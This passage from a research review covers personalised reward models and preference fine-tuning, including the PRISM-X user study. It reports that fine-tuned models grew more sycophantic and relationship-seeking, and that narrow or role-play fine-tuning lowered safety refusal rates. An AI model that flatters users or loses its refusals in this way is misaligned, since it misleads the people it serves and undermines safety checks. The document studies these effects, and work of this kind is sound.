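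| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% opposed | Agreement with the majority | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 100% by design |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 100% by design |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |

The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because each user's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each agree with the majority 69% of the time.

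The room for personalisation is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the user's own consistency. Suppose a user has a usual answer to every pair and gives it 90% of the time, and that this answer matches the majority's on 80% of pairs. Suppose also that the pooled model always predicts the majority's choice. It is then right $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of the time. A perfect personal model would be right 90% of the time, so the room is 16 points. If the user gives their usual answer with probability $q$, and it matches the majority's on a share $m$ of pairs, the room is

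$$(2q-1)(1-m)$$

If 95% of the user's usual answers matched the majority's, the room for improvement would be only 4 points. If 80% still matched but the user gave their usual answer only 75% of the time, the room would shrink from 16 points to 10, although their taste would be just as unusual. Estimating the ceiling by asking the same question twice gives a slightly low figure, because the first user, whose ceiling is 90%, would repeat their choice only $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time.

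The gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the highest achievable accuracy is misleading, because real pooled models don't predict the majority perfectly. On TL;DR, the majority's choice matched each annotator's at least 81% of the time, but the pooled model was right only 64% of the time, so roughly half of its errors weren't caused by differences in taste. Dong and colleagues think people are probably no more than 90% consistent, which would mean accuracy on TL;DR could rise by up to 26 points, the same as on PersonalLLM. But a better pooled model could achieve most of that gain without knowing who anyone was.

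### Which methods gained, and where

The table gives the average accuracy of each method with its largest training set.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Three of the user's past choices in a prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Shared model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
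| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Shared model with user embeddings | 88% | 68% | 86% |

The last method, the reward-model version of P-RLHF, beat pooled training by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and only 4 on TL;DR. (The paper's abstract puts the largest difference between methods at 36%.) On P-SOUPS, opposed labels had reduced the pooled model to guessing. TL;DR has more strongly contested pairs than PersonalLLM but gained less. One likely reason is that some of the disagreement between real annotators is inconsistency rather than a difference in preference.

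A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, but sharing data through user embeddings improved on it by 2 to 6 points when both methods had thousands of labels per user. With only 1,000 training pairs from that dataset, separate models reached 74% and the shared model 55%. With 10,000 pairs, the shared model led by 83% to 79%. The shared model has to learn whose labels conflict before its embeddings are useful, and 1,000 pairs may not have been enough for that.

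Personal preferences are still hard to predict, even with newer models. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three domains. Larger models did not always score higher, since a 7-billion-weight InternLM2 reward model outscored the 20-billion-weight version in every domain.

A gain from a personal model may come from the extra training rather than from the user's data. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) tests this by also training each user's adapter on another user's history. The experiment used people's past records, as OPPU does, and placed the personal adapter on top of one shared by everyone. Film-tagging accuracy rose 12.7 points, from 36.1% to 48.8%, with the user's own history, but only 1.2 points with another user's. Most of that gain therefore came from the user's own data, but it was concentrated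 in users with many requests. When every user is weighted equally, the gain was 3.0 points with their own history and 1.0 with another user's. Four of the other six tasks improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

### New users with 30 labels

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) predicts a new user's preferences from examples, without changing any weights for that user. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, define a group broadly enough to include a single person. The method has four steps:

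1. A frozen language model converts each prompt and answer into one vector, by averaging its internal vectors for all the tokens.
2. Training picks a known user and randomly splits that user's labels into examples and test items. A small separate transformer receives the vectors for both, but only the examples' labels.
3. The transformer predicts the missing labels, and training adjusts its weights to make the right ones more probable. This repeats with different users and different numbers of examples.
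4. For a new user, the system supplies that person's labelled examples, and the transformer scores new answers.

The original tests of GPO used opinion surveys. In the tests on individual respondents, GPO used 12 of each person's 30 answers as examples and predicted the rest better than the rival methods did.

In tests by Dong and colleagues on new PersonalLLM users, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 preference pairs from each user, compared with 74% for the pooled model. With 100 or 300 pairs, GPO reached 85%, the same as separate reward models trained on the full data. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's pairs reduced its accuracy to 71–73%, and using the reward model of the most similar known user gave 73–75%.

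However, PersonalLLM creates additional users by mixing existing reward models, so its new users probably resemble known ones more than real new users would. On P-SOUPS, GPO did no better than chance even for known users. Six users with opposed preferences may be too few for GPO to learn how preferences vary.

### Users outvoted by the majority

One of PersonalLLM's eight users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model predicted this user's choices correctly only 35% of the time. A separate reward model reached 71%, and GPO reached 81%. The shared model with user embeddings had the best average accuracy across users but reached only 57% for this one, below the 67% that would come from always predicting the opposite of the majority's choice.

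GPO did well for this user but scored below 50% for two of the others. Separate models did worse than the pooled model for two users, by 2 and 5 points. Gârbacea argues that personalisation improves service for minority users without making it worse for the majority. In this test, that was true of the shared model with user embeddings, which matched or beat the pooled model for all eight users, but not of the other methods that helped the minority user.

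Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found a similar gap in newer experiments. On PersonalLLM, P-RLHF predicted 70% of minority users' choices and 89% of the majority's. GPO predicted 34% of the minority's choices, compared with 57% for the pooled model, so GPO's good result for the single user above may not generalise. The loss adds up errors over all the labels, so common preferences dominate training even when the model's input identifies who gave each label.

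Their remedy first trains a model on everyone's data, then continues training it on each minority group's labels to make a specialist for that group. A single final model learns to reproduce the score gaps of whichever specialist matches each training pair, while still fitting the real choices. The method needs group labels only during training. It raised accuracy to 75% for the minority and 91% for the majority. Giving minority labels more weight takes less work and achieved much of this improvement, reaching 73% and 90%.

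### The personalisation tax

Fitting a reward model to one user may make it worse at judgements that shouldn't depend on users' tastes. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax. To measure it, they took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench. In this test, a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, for example a refusal over a harmful reply to a dangerous request.

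| Training data and method | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| PersonalLLM, one model per user | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| TL;DR, one model per user | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |

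In the paper's detailed results, per-user models lost up to 20 points on ordinary chat, 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning, although the paper reports a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. Pooled training on the same labels lowered scores more in every category, including by 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning. The term "personalisation tax" is therefore misleading, because the losses came from fine-tuning on this data, and fitting a separate model to each user made them smaller.

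Several causes are plausible, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Training on style labels does nothing to preserve what the model knew about safety or mathematics. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the same weakness in commercial fine-tuning services, where the provider trains a model to refuse harmful requests, a customer then fine-tunes it, and nobody repeats the safety training. A user's taste can also conflict with good judgement. If someone always prefers the fuller answer, their reward model may learn to score a detailed harmful reply above a short refusal. In pooled P-SOUPS training, opposing labels push the two answers' scores together, which may erase distinctions the model had already learned.

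### From reward scores to an assistant's answers

A reward model that ranks a harmful reply too highly doesn't by itself make an assistant unsafe. The language model has to produce such a reply before the reward model can favour it, and the KL penalty limits how much training can change the language model. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models fine-tuned on deliberately harmful data preferred the harmful answer in 88% to 98% of new pairs. DPO on the same data made Llama 3.1 8B favour the harmful answer in 67% to 71% of pairs, but none of the 800 answers it then wrote was misaligned.

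Serious damage can also go undetected in overall scores on benchmarks like RewardBench. The corrupted Llama reward models in that study lost less than 5.5 points overall on a general benchmark. Testing a personalised assistant therefore requires reading the answers it writes.

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately to play each of 95 fictional characters. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, and the drop was larger for more villainous characters. This is only an analogy for personal training, because the models learned to imitate characters, not to please users. Still, refusals fell even though most of the training data was not about anything harmful.

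Training on real individuals' data has had mixed effects on factual ability. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for each of 150 people on the web pages they had visited, using a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice control questions rose from 50% to at least 70% when the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the wording of each answer. When they used the option letter the model chose instead, the adapted models did no better than chance. The adapters had added knowledge, but training on plain text doesn't teach a model to follow a question's format. Wigbels and colleagues also note that narrow training without general data is a known cause of lost instruction-following. The adapters moved away from each participant's own mistakes instead of reproducing them.

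The damage is not inevitable. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, trained user embeddings and a shared model on feedback from 256 simulated users. The average score for completing tasks in the way the user liked rose from 2.4 to between 4.6 and 4.7 out of 10, and the model largely kept its general abilities. Besides a KL penalty, they used the reward

$$r=r_{\text{complete}}\times r_{\text{personal}}$$

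where $r_{\text{complete}}$ is 1 if a separate language model judges the task complete and 0 otherwise. An answer that suits the user's taste but leaves out key points earns nothing. This protects only what the judge checks, which here did not include safety. With real users, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning also increased sycophancy.

Personalizing a model without changing its weights can cause these problems too. In *PrefDisco* (2025), average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 61.8% when models tailored their reasoning to stated preferences, and to 60.1% when they had to discover them by asking. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), Sun, Zhan and colleagues found that simulated learners gave 10.5% fewer correct answers on average after consulting a model that had retrieved their personal history.

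### Keeping some things out of reach

One remedy applies the KL penalty only to the training examples that need it. For each example, *Beware of Your Po!* compares how much the text's probability rises when the prompt describes the character, and when it also contains unsafe instructions. If the unsafe instructions raise the probability more, the penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that example. For ten characters on Llama 3 8B, this raised the average refusal rate across three safety tests from 73% to 87%, compared with 95% before fine-tuning, and role-playing quality didn't suffer. A developer could try the same with a user's profile in place of the character's.

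Another approach gives everyone's reward a common part that personal training can't change. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) divides the reward into a component that varies between users and a shared one for safety, and learns both from many people's choices. The division is not unique, as the paper acknowledges, and anything else all the raters like could end up in the shared part. A strong preference can also outweigh a fixed safety penalty. If an unsafe answer loses 3 points for safety but gains 4 for suiting the user's taste, it still comes out ahead. A filter avoids this by rejecting the answer whatever its personal score. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters answers this way.

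Somebody still has to decide what the filter should reject. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose three tiers of rules:

1. The model provider must block outputs that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence.
2. The model provider or the company that builds the application may add its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on contested subjects.
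3. The user decides everything else within those limits.

A lower tier can never override a higher one, so a user can make a model rude but can't train it to give bomb-making advice the provider has forbidden. The proposal specifies who decides, but not which restrictions belong in the second tier. Gârbacea suggests deciding what to personalise by who bears the consequences. Tone, length and level of expertise mainly affect the user, so they can be personalised. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms others should stay the same for everyone. For value-laden and emotionally charged topics, which fall in between, Gârbacea would allow personalisation only with transparency and user control.

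Safety can require personalisation, though. A film about suicide may be a reasonable recommendation for most adults but a bad one for someone recently bereaved. *SafeCRS* (2026) trains film recommenders to respect such individual limits, and reports almost no violations, with recommendations at least as good as GPT-4's. A system can apply both common and individual rules if a user's settings can add restrictions but not remove the common ones.

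Limits like these are hard to enforce once a model's weights are public. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues point out that anyone with enough skill and computing power could then build their own personalised system, and the provider would have no control over how they trained it.

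## What did people prefer when they judged the models themselves?

People preferred fine-tuned models to an ordinary one, but models trained on each person's own ratings did only slightly better than a model trained on everyone's. The main evidence is PRISM-X, for which Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated answers for PRISM. Unlike the tests of PReF and FSPO on volunteers, PRISM-X included a model trained on pooled preferences, so it can separate the effect of personalisation from that of preference training in general.

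### How the experiment worked

The participants came from 52 countries. They had given their original ratings in late 2023 and returned in September 2025. Each compared four models:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, with no further training.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO on all PRISM participants' labels.
- **Personal:** the same model after P-DPO on the same labels, with ten mixing weights for each participant.
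- **Prompted:** an unmodified Llama model with information about the participant in its instructions. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to the version with 8 or 70 billion weights. They also randomised whether the instructions contained only demographics, or also the participant's stated wishes and a profile written by GPT-4o.

Participants held four sets of conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial, and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. Each time, they typed one opening message, read an answer from every model without knowing which was which, and picked their favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

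### Most of the gain came from pooled training

| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating, relative to generic | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. Personalizing the model added 1.5 points out of 100, which is small compared with the variation in a person's ratings (a standard deviation of about 22 points after allowing for the model and the topic). In the rankings after the conversations, people placed the personal model above the pooled one 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%).

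The difference in willingness to pay was ten cents a week, on an average bid of $2.96. Both this difference and the difference in first choices were borderline statistically significant. The bids were hypothetical, since nobody received a subscription.

Even the personal model's 1.5-point lead may be too high. In 6.7% of conversations, a model failed to answer at least once and the participant saw an error message. A failure on the first turn lowered the rating by about 56 points, and the pooled model failed most often. The 1.5-point figure includes a statistical correction for these failures, but when Kirk and colleagues left out the affected conversations instead, the lead was 0.9 points. It was 0.7 when they left out every set of four containing a failure, and 0.4 when they left out every participant who had seen one. The first-choice percentages aren't affected because they include only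 trials without errors.

The personal model rated slightly below the pooled model in conversations on any subject and 2.7 points above it in controversial ones. This would be expected if personalisation helps most where people disagree, but the difference between the two kinds of conversation was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants also picked the opening answer that felt most personalised to them. They chose the prompted model's answer least often, although it was the only model with a written description of them, and they didn't reliably distinguish the personal model from the pooled one. In 79% of trials, the answer they picked as most personalised was also their favourite. People may call an answer personalised simply because they like it, which would make these judgements a poor test of whether a system has learned anything about them.

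### How much of the preference was for longer answers?

All four models were instructed to answer in about 50 words. Their opening answers averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones, or about 44, 51 and 59 words at six characters per word. People therefore preferred the models that went over the requested length.

Each additional 100 characters in an answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' answers, which were 49 characters longer than the generic model's, would multiply their odds against it by 1.25. The prompted model's answers were 44 characters shorter, which would multiply its odds by 0.82. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model, 1.46 for the personal one and 0.80 for the prompted one. Length could therefore explain most of the pooled model's advantage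 on opening answers and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage.

Kirk and colleagues then adjusted all the results for length:

| Measure, relative to generic | Personal | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite opening answer, before adjustment | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| The same, after adjustment | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Odds of being ranked first after the conversation, before adjustment | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
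| The same, after adjustment | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating, before adjustment | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| The same, after adjustment | +3.3 | +2.5 | −2.0 |

They take the personal model's remaining advantage over the generic one as a sign that individual embeddings capture more than a taste for long answers. But the pooled model also kept an advantage over the generic one in rankings and ratings, so the more important comparison is between the personal and pooled models. On opening answers, the personal model's odds stayed about 12% higher than the pooled model's. Length can't explain this difference, because the two models' answers had the same average length. After full conversations, the two were equally likely to be ranked first, and the difference in ratings fell to 0.7 points.

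The length adjustment for full conversations may remove too much. Someone who likes a model may talk to it for longer, so length can be a result of preference as well as a cause. A longer answer may also be better because it contains more useful advice. Only an experiment that varied length independently of the model could separate these effects.

### Flattery and friendliness

To see what else fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy covered excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant behaving like a friend instead of a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete, tailored content, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions. GPT-5.4's scores agreed closely when it scored the same conversations again, but people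 might have scored them differently.

The table compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two. The last column shows the change in each trait multiplied by the associated difference in rating, holding the other traits and length constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Implied rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Length | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
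| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Together these come to about 6.0 of the 6.9 points by which the fine-tuned models were rated above the other two on average. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking would account for about a quarter of the difference. These are correlations, so another quality that tends to accompany flattery could explain part of its apparent effect. Opinionatedness fell by 0.11 and had no measurable relation to ratings.

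The fine-tuned models were not extremely sycophantic. The personal model had the highest averages, at 3.1 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking. The main analysis combines the personal and pooled models, so it shows an effect of preference training in general, separate from any personalisation tax.

People may reward these traits because agreement and warmth are pleasant immediately, while the harm from a flattering answer may appear only after someone has acted on it, too late to affect a rating given after two minutes. Preference training then makes the rewarded behaviour more common, so people in the next round of labelling compare answers that are already more flattering. Kirk and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to act prosocially, and repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. PRISM-X didn't measure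 long-term effects.

It did find a small feedback loop within conversations with the fine-tuned models. When a participant's message scored one point higher on sycophancy, the model's reply scored 0.15 points higher, controlling for the sycophancy of its previous reply. A more sycophantic reply was in turn followed by a participant message that scored 0.06 points higher.

### What people did and what they said they wanted

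A participant's ratings and bids indicated the same best model 72% of the time. Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model each person wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, how many messages they sent to each model, and how much they typed. These behaviours matched the person's stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People typed 13 more characters to the personal model than to the generic one.

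The experiment probably weakened this link, because participants had to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, while in ordinary use they could have abandoned the ones they disliked. Still, a company that infers preferences from engagement could learn something quite different from what its users would say they prefer.

In 2023, participants also described how they wanted an AI model to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that their description still represented their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When invited to edit it, 47% did, mostly with small changes. Of the 20 themes in these descriptions, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

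This is reassuring for systems that store a written profile, but it is weaker evidence about the personal model. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, and broad wishes for honesty or politeness are unlikely to change. The personal model learned from ratings, and PRISM participants' stated wishes had only weakly predicted those. Their taste in answers could have changed even if their general principles had not.

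Participants also rated six sources of data for personalisation on usefulness, comfort and control. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Source of data | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or mental health | 50 |
| Physical reactions recorded by a camera | 36 |

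People thought chat history would be nearly as useful as written instructions, but scored it about 15 points lower on control. Ratings scored high, which favours training models on personal preferences. However, participants were asked about ratings "like the answers you gave in this study", and people who had twice agreed to rate answers for research may be unusually comfortable with rating them.

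### Could simulated users have given the same answer?

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, stated wishes and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it talked to the models itself before ranking them.

Both versions matched people's overall preferences closely. The estimated chances of each model being ranked first correlated at 0.98 or higher with the human results. But a high correlation across only four models is easy to achieve when two are clearly better than the others. The version that read real conversations wrongly put the pooled model ahead of the personal one, which is the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

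For individuals, GPT-4o did much worse. It identified a participant's favourite in 40% of trials from the real conversations and in 32% from conversations it held itself, compared with 25% by chance. Giving it the participant's real opening message before its own conversations didn't help. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. This is a generous upper limit for GPT-4o's accuracy, because participants gave both judgements within minutes of each other and might be less consistent if they judged the same conversations again a week later.

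One reason for GPT-4o's errors was the order of the models. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%. People ranked the model in each position best in 23% to 29% of trials. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias largely averages out across many trials, but it can still determine the result of any single trial.

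The simulated users also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while real participants raised abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and recent news as well. The simulated users flattered the models far more, averaging 3.4 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for people, and in response the models became more sycophantic overall, more specific and more opinionated. A simulated test can therefore be misleading even if the simulated user judges each answer exactly as the real person would, because the answers are different.

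This matters for earlier studies that simulated their participants. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play PRISM participants, P-DPO won or tied in 66% of its comparisons with pooled DPO, whereas PRISM-X participants preferred it 51% of the time. The tests used different models and treated ties differently, so simulation may not explain the whole difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also used GPT-4o to play PRISM participants, and had another model rewrite one answer in each pair to suit the participant's described traits. This probably made the preferred answer easier to guess than in a real conversation.

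Language models are better at judging whether an answer fits a written preference. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers saw a stated preference and chose which of two answers fitted it better, or called a tie. Their majority verdict agreed with a model judge's on about 76% of single-turn comparisons. The volunteers and the judge could both see the preference, whereas a model simulating a PRISM participant has to infer tastes that the person's profile may not mention. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer or specially trained simulators might do better.

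### Why was the personal gain so small?

The shortage of labels is a plausible cause. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, but by the formula for a linear reward model, ten weights would need about 50 labels for reasonable accuracy. This is only a rough guide because the personal model is not linear. Training also went through the data just once, so there were few updates to move each person's weights away from their starting values.

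The 50-word limit may also have left even a perfect personal model with little to adapt. It applied both to the answers people rated in 2023 and to those they compared in 2025. Short answers leave little room for differences in structure, depth or the number of examples, which are some of the things people may disagree about most.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. The personal and pooled models were built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so its weaknesses affected both. A larger model might use a personal embedding better, but the experiment doesn't show this.

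The models' small size matters more when interpreting the poor result of prompting, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. They used Llama models from 2024 and didn't optimise the prompts. But size alone doesn't explain the result, since people rated the prompted 70-billion-weight model 6 points lower than the prompted 8-billion-weight one. Newer models can also personalise badly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave relevant facts about real users to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although language models widely rated them as better. However, the judges were hired annotators, who might have missed improvements that the users themselves would have noticed.

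There may also have been little to gain from personalization. People may mostly agree about what makes a short answer good, and the pooled model could already adapt to the subjects each person raised. P-GenRM and Meta Reward Modeling also gained little over pooled models on PRISM.

PRISM-X doesn't show which of these explanations is right, partly because it didn't test the personal model with the wrong person's embedding. P-DPO has a different loss from pooled DPO and extra vectors, as well as using personal data, so even the small gain might have nothing to do with the individual. A better experiment would keep one trained model and change only the embedding, showing each participant answers generated with their own embedding, another participant's, and the generic one. If participants liked all three kinds of answer equally, the model would have learned nothing useful about their individual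 preferences.

The two most plausible causes are too few labels and the word limit. Repeating that comparison with 20, 50 and 200 recent labels per person, with and without the word limit, would test both. If people supplied too few labels, the advantage of a person's own embedding should grow with the number of labels. If the word limit was the problem, the advantage should grow when people both label and compare longer answers, even with the same number of labels. If neither change helped, it would be more likely that tastes in this setting are mostly shared or that P-DPO is poor at learning individual tastes. Testing a different personalization method could distinguish between those two explanations.

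Judging by the statistical uncertainty in PRISM-X, such an experiment would need about 840 participants with four trials each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 rating points. It would need about 3,900 to detect the 0.7 points that remained after adjusting for length.

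## When is it better to adapt the model at inference time?

Inference-time adaptation is usually the better starting point when users can say what they want, have rated very few outputs, or use a model with closed weights. Training has the clearer advantage when a small model has to imitate someone's behaviour from a long history. The prompted models did worst in PRISM-X, but they were small models from 2024, and much of the other evidence against prompting comes from even smaller models.

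### Describing the user in the prompt

A written profile, such as "prefers concise answers with tables", goes into every prompt. Retrieval selects different material for each request:

1. The system splits the user's history into records and indexes them, often by a vector that represents each record's meaning.
2. When a request arrives, it finds the records most similar to it.
3. It adds those records to the prompt, and the model answers with them in view.

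A profile suits preferences that apply to nearly every request, while details that matter only occasionally, such as what the user told a particular client last month, are better retrieved when needed.

A language model asked to summarise a user's history may include their job and home town but leave out that they dislike bullet points. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, a method that trains the summariser to include details that help predict the user's preferences. A reward model reads the summary and predicts which answers the user would prefer. The two models are trained together, and the summariser learns by reinforcement learning to write summaries that improve those predictions. The reward model's accuracy was 11% to 77% better than a pooled reward model's. The summaries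 also helped GPT-4o, which PLUS had not trained. Its answers with the summary won 72% of comparisons with its default answers.

A system can also learn which prompt suits a user without describing the user. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) wrote prompts for six tutors, such as a rigorous prover and a patient step-by-step coach. For each of a student's 24 questions, their method shows answers from two of the tutors, and the student picks one. For each new student, the method starts from earlier students' preferences and adjusts after every choice. The paper measures loss as how far both answers fall short of the student's favourite. The method's loss was 44% to 48% lower than the loss from showing two tutors at random. This reduction was a little over half that of a reference method given each student's best settings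 from the start.

This test used strong 2026 models, with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the answers and GPT-6 Luna playing the students. It shows that a current model can produce usefully different styles from instructions alone, at least for simulated students. The researchers also guessed what the described students would prefer. GPT-6 Luna's choices matched the guesses of two of the researchers 73% and 74% of the time, and those two agreed with each other 70% of the time.

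### Choosing among candidate answers

A system can also use a personal reward model to pick the best of several finished answers. This doesn't require access to the weights of the model that generated them, and the answers can come from different models, which is known as routing.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, compared such selection with prompting. They first used about 115,000 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors in 2024 and 2025 to estimate how tastes vary. They estimated that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% dislike tables. They then simulated users with tastes drawn from this distribution. For the prompting test, they turned each user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions. The table shows how often the user would prefer each system's answer to an ordinary one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model with the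 highest average score of the ten they compared.

| What the system does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks from ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Picks from ten Gemini answers for the average user | 56% |
| Picks from ten Gemini answers for this user | 61% |
| Picks from ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
| States this user's tastes in Gemini's prompt | 68% |
| Picks a model for this user, then states the tastes in its prompt | 72% |
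| Picks from six models' answers, written with and without the stated tastes | 77% |

Stating the user's tastes in one prompt did about as well as choosing among ten models' answers, and it required only one answer. The gain was specific to the user, since the average user would have preferred the adapted answer only 49% of the time. Using ten different models helped only when the system had information about the user. For the average user, ten attempts by Gemini were slightly better than one from each of the ten models.

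In all the personal rows, the system is given the user's exact tastes. When it had to learn them from 40 simulated choices, the win rate for picking among ten models' answers fell from 65% to 60%. Instructions based on 40 choices achieved 63% of the gain achieved with known tastes. Choosing one model in advance, which avoids generating ten answers, won only 53% of the time after 40 choices.

No person judged these answers. The same estimated preferences were used to create the simulated users and to score the results, so any error in them affects both. For example, links account for 42% of the gain from prompting, but a link raises the score even if it is broken. If links were worth nothing, prompting would win 61% of the time and routing 64%. Fradkin and colleagues also couldn't distinguish stable differences between people from day-to-day changes in what one person wants. If many of the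 differences are day-to-day changes, neither a profile nor a history of choices will predict the next request as well as the simulation suggests.

### Guiding the answer token by token

Selection can only use what the candidates happen to contain. Guided generation applies the user's preferences while the model is writing. At each step, it multiplies the model's probability for a possible next token $a$ by a factor that depends on the user:

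$$\pi_u(a\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{V_u(x,\,y_{<t},\,a)/\beta}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $V_u$ estimates how much the user will like the finished answer if it continues with $a$. This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, applied one token at a time. Suppose the model gives a formal opening word a probability of 60% and a casual one 40%, and the casual one leads to answers that score 1 point higher for this user. With $\beta=1$, the casual word's probability rises to 64%.

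The main difficulty is estimating $V_u$, because an ordinary reward model is trained on complete answers and can be badly wrong about half a sentence. The method also takes a lot of computation. Scoring ten possible tokens at each step of a 200-token answer takes 2,000 evaluations, compared with ten for choosing among ten finished answers. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

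T-POP, a 2026 example that Puech and colleagues cite, steers generation with a reward it learns from the user's comparisons during use. CoPe also guides each token, but it requires training an adapter for the user first.

### Guiding an image generator

People who struggle to describe their visual taste can still comment on a picture in front of them. Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *ViPer*, ask a new user for comments on about eight to 20 pictures. A vision-language model converts the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colors". The image generator's text encoder $E$ turns the prompt and both lists into vectors, and ViPer combines them:

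$$p=E(\text{prompt})+s\,\big(E(\text{liked})-E(\text{disliked})\big)$$

The user sets the strength $s$ with a slider, from 0 for an ordinary picture to 1 for full personalisation. ViPer also uses the difference between the two lists to adjust the noise estimate at every denoising step. The generator, Stable Diffusion, needs no further training.

In a study with 20 people, each participant saw eight pictures made from the same prompt. When only one of the eight was personalised, participants ranked it first 86.1% of the time. When the other seven followed other participants' tastes, they ranked their own first 65.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Few studies include this second comparison. If people's choices follow the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.4% rate among eight pictures means that participants would prefer their own to any one of the others about 93%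 of the time.

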